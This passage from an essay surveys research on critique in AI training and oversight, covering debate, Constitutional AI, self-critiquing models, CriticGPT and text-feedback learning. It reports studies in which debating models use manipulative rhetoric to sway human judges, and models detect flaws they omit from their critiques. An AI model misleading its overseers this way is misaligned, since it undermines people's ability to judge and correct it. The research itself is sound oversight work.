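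The theory also had a flaw, because an honest agent might need an exponential number of steps to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced rules under which the honest agent needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest agent uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 30, this could be the difference between 900 steps (30²) and about a billion (2³⁰). Later work such as *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) develops the theory further, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how debate could support an argument that a system is safe.

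### Training a model on what people write

Ziegler's team had suggested in 2019 that people describe what was wrong with a summary. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tried this on 5,000 Reddit posts. For each post, text-davinci-001 wrote a summary, and a paid annotator described its most important fault. The model used the comment to write five revisions, then picked the one it rated best at addressing the comment. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the chosen revision directly from the post, so that users of the finished model wouldn't need to give feedback.

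The annotators also chose between two other summaries of each post and wrote an ideal one themselves. This let the team compare critique, comparisons and demonstrations on the same posts. Judges preferred the summaries of the model trained on revisions over human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained on the annotators' own summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

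Comparisons did better than either. Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on the annotators' choices and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries by text-davinci-001. The chosen summaries beat those from all the fine-tuned models, though this method requires far more computation for each summary. When the reward model instead picked from 64 summaries by the model trained on written feedback, people preferred the result to a human-written summary 50.8% of the time. The combination beat each method alone, so the comments and the choices probably gave the system different information.

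The comments might have helped more if the model had followed them better. When the model revised a summary once using the annotator's comment, it fixed the described fault only 49.6% of the time, compared with 30.8% when it revised without seeing the comment. Much of the improvement came from trying again. Judges preferred the revision to the original summary 59.4% of the time when the model had no feedback, and 63.9% of the time when it revised once with feedback.

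Smaller models could hardly use comments. In an easier test, Scheurer and colleagues asked models to remove up to three specific words from a sentence. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, while a 6.7-billion-parameter version did so 8.2% of the time. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler's team used in 2019 was smaller still. Their proposal was good, but this way of carrying it out would very likely have failed at the time, so they lost little by continuing with comparisons.

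### Models that criticize themselves

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a model instead of a person to write the critiques and corrections. The team started with a model trained to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi. They then asked the model to identify what was harmful about its answer, following one of 16 written principles, and to rewrite the answer to remove the harm. They did this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, choosing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions.

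They also tested whether the critiques were necessary by asking the model to revise its answers without writing one first. Small models did worse without critiques, but large models showed no noticeable difference. The team read critiques by their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and found that it "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". They kept the critique step partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That reason is weak if the model revises equally well without a critique, because the critique may then have little to do with what the model changes.

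Constitutional AI is a well-known example of self-critique, but its second and final stage returned to comparisons, this time made by a model. The model read two answers and chose the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices replaced human judgements of harm in an otherwise ordinary RLHF procedure. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm.

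In one version, the model wrote out its reasons before choosing, as some reward models now do. Writing reasons made large models significantly more accurate on 438 test questions about which answer was better, but it also made them too confident. Once a model had argued for an answer, it gave that answer a probability close to 100%, and the assistant trained on these labels learned to respond in more extreme ways. Limiting every probability to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

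A rubric makes a judge's reasons more systematic by listing what a good answer should contain. In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues proposed using rubrics as rewards on tasks whose answers a program can't check. Suppose a rubric for a news summary gives 5 points for inventing nothing, 3 for including the date and 2 for naming the people involved. A summary that invents nothing and names everyone, but leaves out the date, scores 7. Developers can see where it lost points, but if training uses only the total, the model doesn't receive that information, which a critique could include. It has to learn by trial and error that adding a date raises the score.

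Grading can keep that information if the model also receives the grader's comments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used this method to prepare its experiment. A language model graded generated debates against a rubric adapted from competitive debating, and its comments guided the rewriting of any that failed.

### Text feedback in reinforcement learning

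In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that gets every attempt wrong learns nothing from them, because all its scores are the same. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the model needs about a thousand attempts to produce one success it can learn from. A critique can make each failure useful by identifying the step that went wrong.

Users, however, want a good answer on the first try, before anyone has criticized it. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) first tried rewarding a model for both its original answer and its revision. The model got better at revising, but its first answers were hardly better than those from ordinary reinforcement learning. They then developed two methods that use critiques to improve first answers.

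One method trains the model to give its revised answer straight away. The model tries again after a critique, and training makes a successful second attempt more likely as a response to the original question. Each second attempt is weighted by its score minus the average score of the first attempts, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Suppose 30% of first attempts are right and the critiques make every second attempt right. Each second attempt then gets a weight of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Comparing the second attempts only with one another would make all the weights zero, and the model would learn nothing from them.

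The other method trains the model to predict the critique as well as to earn rewards. The model has to learn what a critic would notice, though this training doesn't show it a better answer. The table shows how first answers improved. "Rewards only" means ordinary reinforcement learning without critiques.

| Test | Before training | Rewards only | Learning from second attempts | Predicting critiques |
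|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Mathematics problems (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing, scored out of 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains were huge on the puzzles and modest in mathematics. The content of the critiques mattered, because the second-attempt method did worse when the team replaced each critique with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect. But the critic had 235 billion parameters and the learner had 8 billion, so some of the gain may be distillation of the larger model's knowledge of how to solve the puzzles. Andrew Bagnell, one of the inventors of DAgger, also worked on this project. Song and colleagues present text feedback as a cheaper alternative to full demonstrations. Their results are good evidence that a model can learn from a capable critic's words, but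 the experiment included no human critics.

### Critics that help people judge

In the methods above, the model learns directly from critiques. Critiques can instead be shown to the person whose judgement trains the model, as Leike's team had proposed. Research on helping people evaluate models in this way is now called scalable oversight.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to imitate critiques written by people. They then asked labelers to find as many faults as possible in summaries, either alone or with eight suggestions from a model. Labelers with suggestions found about 50% more faults. They found something wrong with 78% of the summaries written by a model, compared with 54% without help.

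More complaints don't necessarily mean better judgement, so the team had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and checked whether other labelers found it. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who had planted the flaws considered the assisted critiques valid almost as often as the unassisted ones (71% against 73%). This is good evidence that critiques improve human judgement, although even with help labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

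Saunders and colleagues also looked for a gap between the flaws a model can detect and those it can explain. They trained the same model to judge whether an answer had a flaw and to describe the flaw. Its judgements appeared to draw on knowledge missing from its critiques, and the gap showed no clear sign of closing in larger models. This matters for safety because a critique can't help a person notice a flaw that the model detected but left out.

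Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. Then they ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. The team trained a reward model on these rankings and used PPO to train CriticGPT to write critiques that scored well.

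Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review, but CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs. The team also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated a "flawless" answer that poorly only 6% of the time. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem.

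CriticGPT also invented bugs, far more than human reviewers did. Its longer critiques caught more real bugs but included more false ones. When contractors edited the model's critiques, the reviews were about as thorough as the model's own and contained fewer invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues couldn't say which balance between missed and invented bugs would be best for training, because it was too expensive to run RLHF at each setting and compare the resulting models. They showed that critics help people find errors, but had to assume that this leads to better models. They also warned that critics might introduce consistent biases into the labels.

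### Whether judges can tell who is right

A critic can be wrong and still convince people. Debate is supposed to prevent this by giving another agent a reason to expose the mistake, and several experiments have had encouraging results. Liu and colleagues cite two studies, including *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), as evidence that debate can help judges who lack expertise or information. But before CriticGPT, most tests of such methods used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read.

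Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetoric could help the wrong side win a debate. Language models debated which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story with a known solution, and 369 people each judged one debate. In most debates, one side argued manipulatively, by dwelling on an early piece of information, making fallacious arguments, using needless jargon, or talking at length. The right side did this in some debates and the wrong side in others. On average, these styles shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

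The effect is probably smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if its rhetoric had swayed at least one of six AI judges and hadn't pushed any the other way. They also couldn't establish an effect for any single style. But only 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had used manipulation. Of those who could, 48% had voted for that side, compared with 63% of the others, so recognizing the manipulation may have protected them.

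Overall, the judges did little better than guessing. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But they used only four stories, and in each story the same side always spoke first, so the culprit may just have been easier to identify in two of them. They also had no group that judged the stories without a debate, so we can't tell whether the debates helped or harmed.

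Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This suggests that a rubric making judges check the evidence before they vote could improve accuracy. Careful people may simply be better at both focusing on evidence and judging correctly, but the rubric would be easy to test.

Critiques are easier to check in some fields than in others. A programmer who doubts a reported bug can run the code, and a judge in the prime-number debate can test the last number. A person reading a critique of medical advice or a research plan may have nothing comparable to check. Critique therefore extends human judgement furthest when a large question can be reduced to a small one whose answer someone can verify. When it can't, training a system to win approval for its critiques creates the same incentive to mislead people as training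 it to win approval for its answers.

### Who writes the critiques now

The people who built RLHF kept working on critique. Jan Leike worked on the 2017 paper, recursive reward modeling, InstructGPT, the 2022 study of self-critique, and CriticGPT. The self-critique study appeared three months after the InstructGPT paper suggested collecting critiques, and Long Ouyang and Jeff Wu worked on both. Critique is missing only from histories that end with ChatGPT, because OpenAI's descriptions of InstructGPT and ChatGPT mention only demonstrations and rankings.

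What changed is who writes the critiques.

| Method | Who writes the critique | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues | Paid annotators | A model revises its answer and learns from the revision |
| Saunders and colleagues | A model that imitates human critiques | A person uses it to find faults |
| Constitutional AI, first stage | The model that wrote the answer | The model revises its answer, and another learns from the revision |
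| McAleese and colleagues | A model trained on human rankings of critiques | A person uses it to review code |
| Song and colleagues | A larger model | The model learns from its second attempt or by predicting the critique |

Two of these teams trained models using critiques written by people. Scheurer's team used them to improve a model's summaries, and Saunders's team used them mainly to teach a model to write critiques. The other three relied mainly on critiques from models. The change makes sense because 5,000 human code reviews at 50 minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours, and the model found more of the bugs than human reviewers did.

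A machine critic can replace some human critiques better than others. Whether a program has a bug doesn't depend on who reviews it, but a model can only predict whether people will find an apology cold or a summary missing something they needed. Constitutional AI used written principles in place of people's opinions, and acknowledges that these were chosen in a fairly ad hoc way. A person's comment could reveal an objection that nobody had thought to include in the principles.

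Chatbot users now write such comments for free, as the WildChat conversations showed. Today's models also follow comments much more reliably than text-davinci-001 could, which removes the main weakness in Scheurer's experiment. Users can't comment on faults they don't see, so their comments don't replace critics like CriticGPT. Comments are better suited to problems like the one Ziegler's team had in 2019, when it had to guess why labelers preferred copied summaries.
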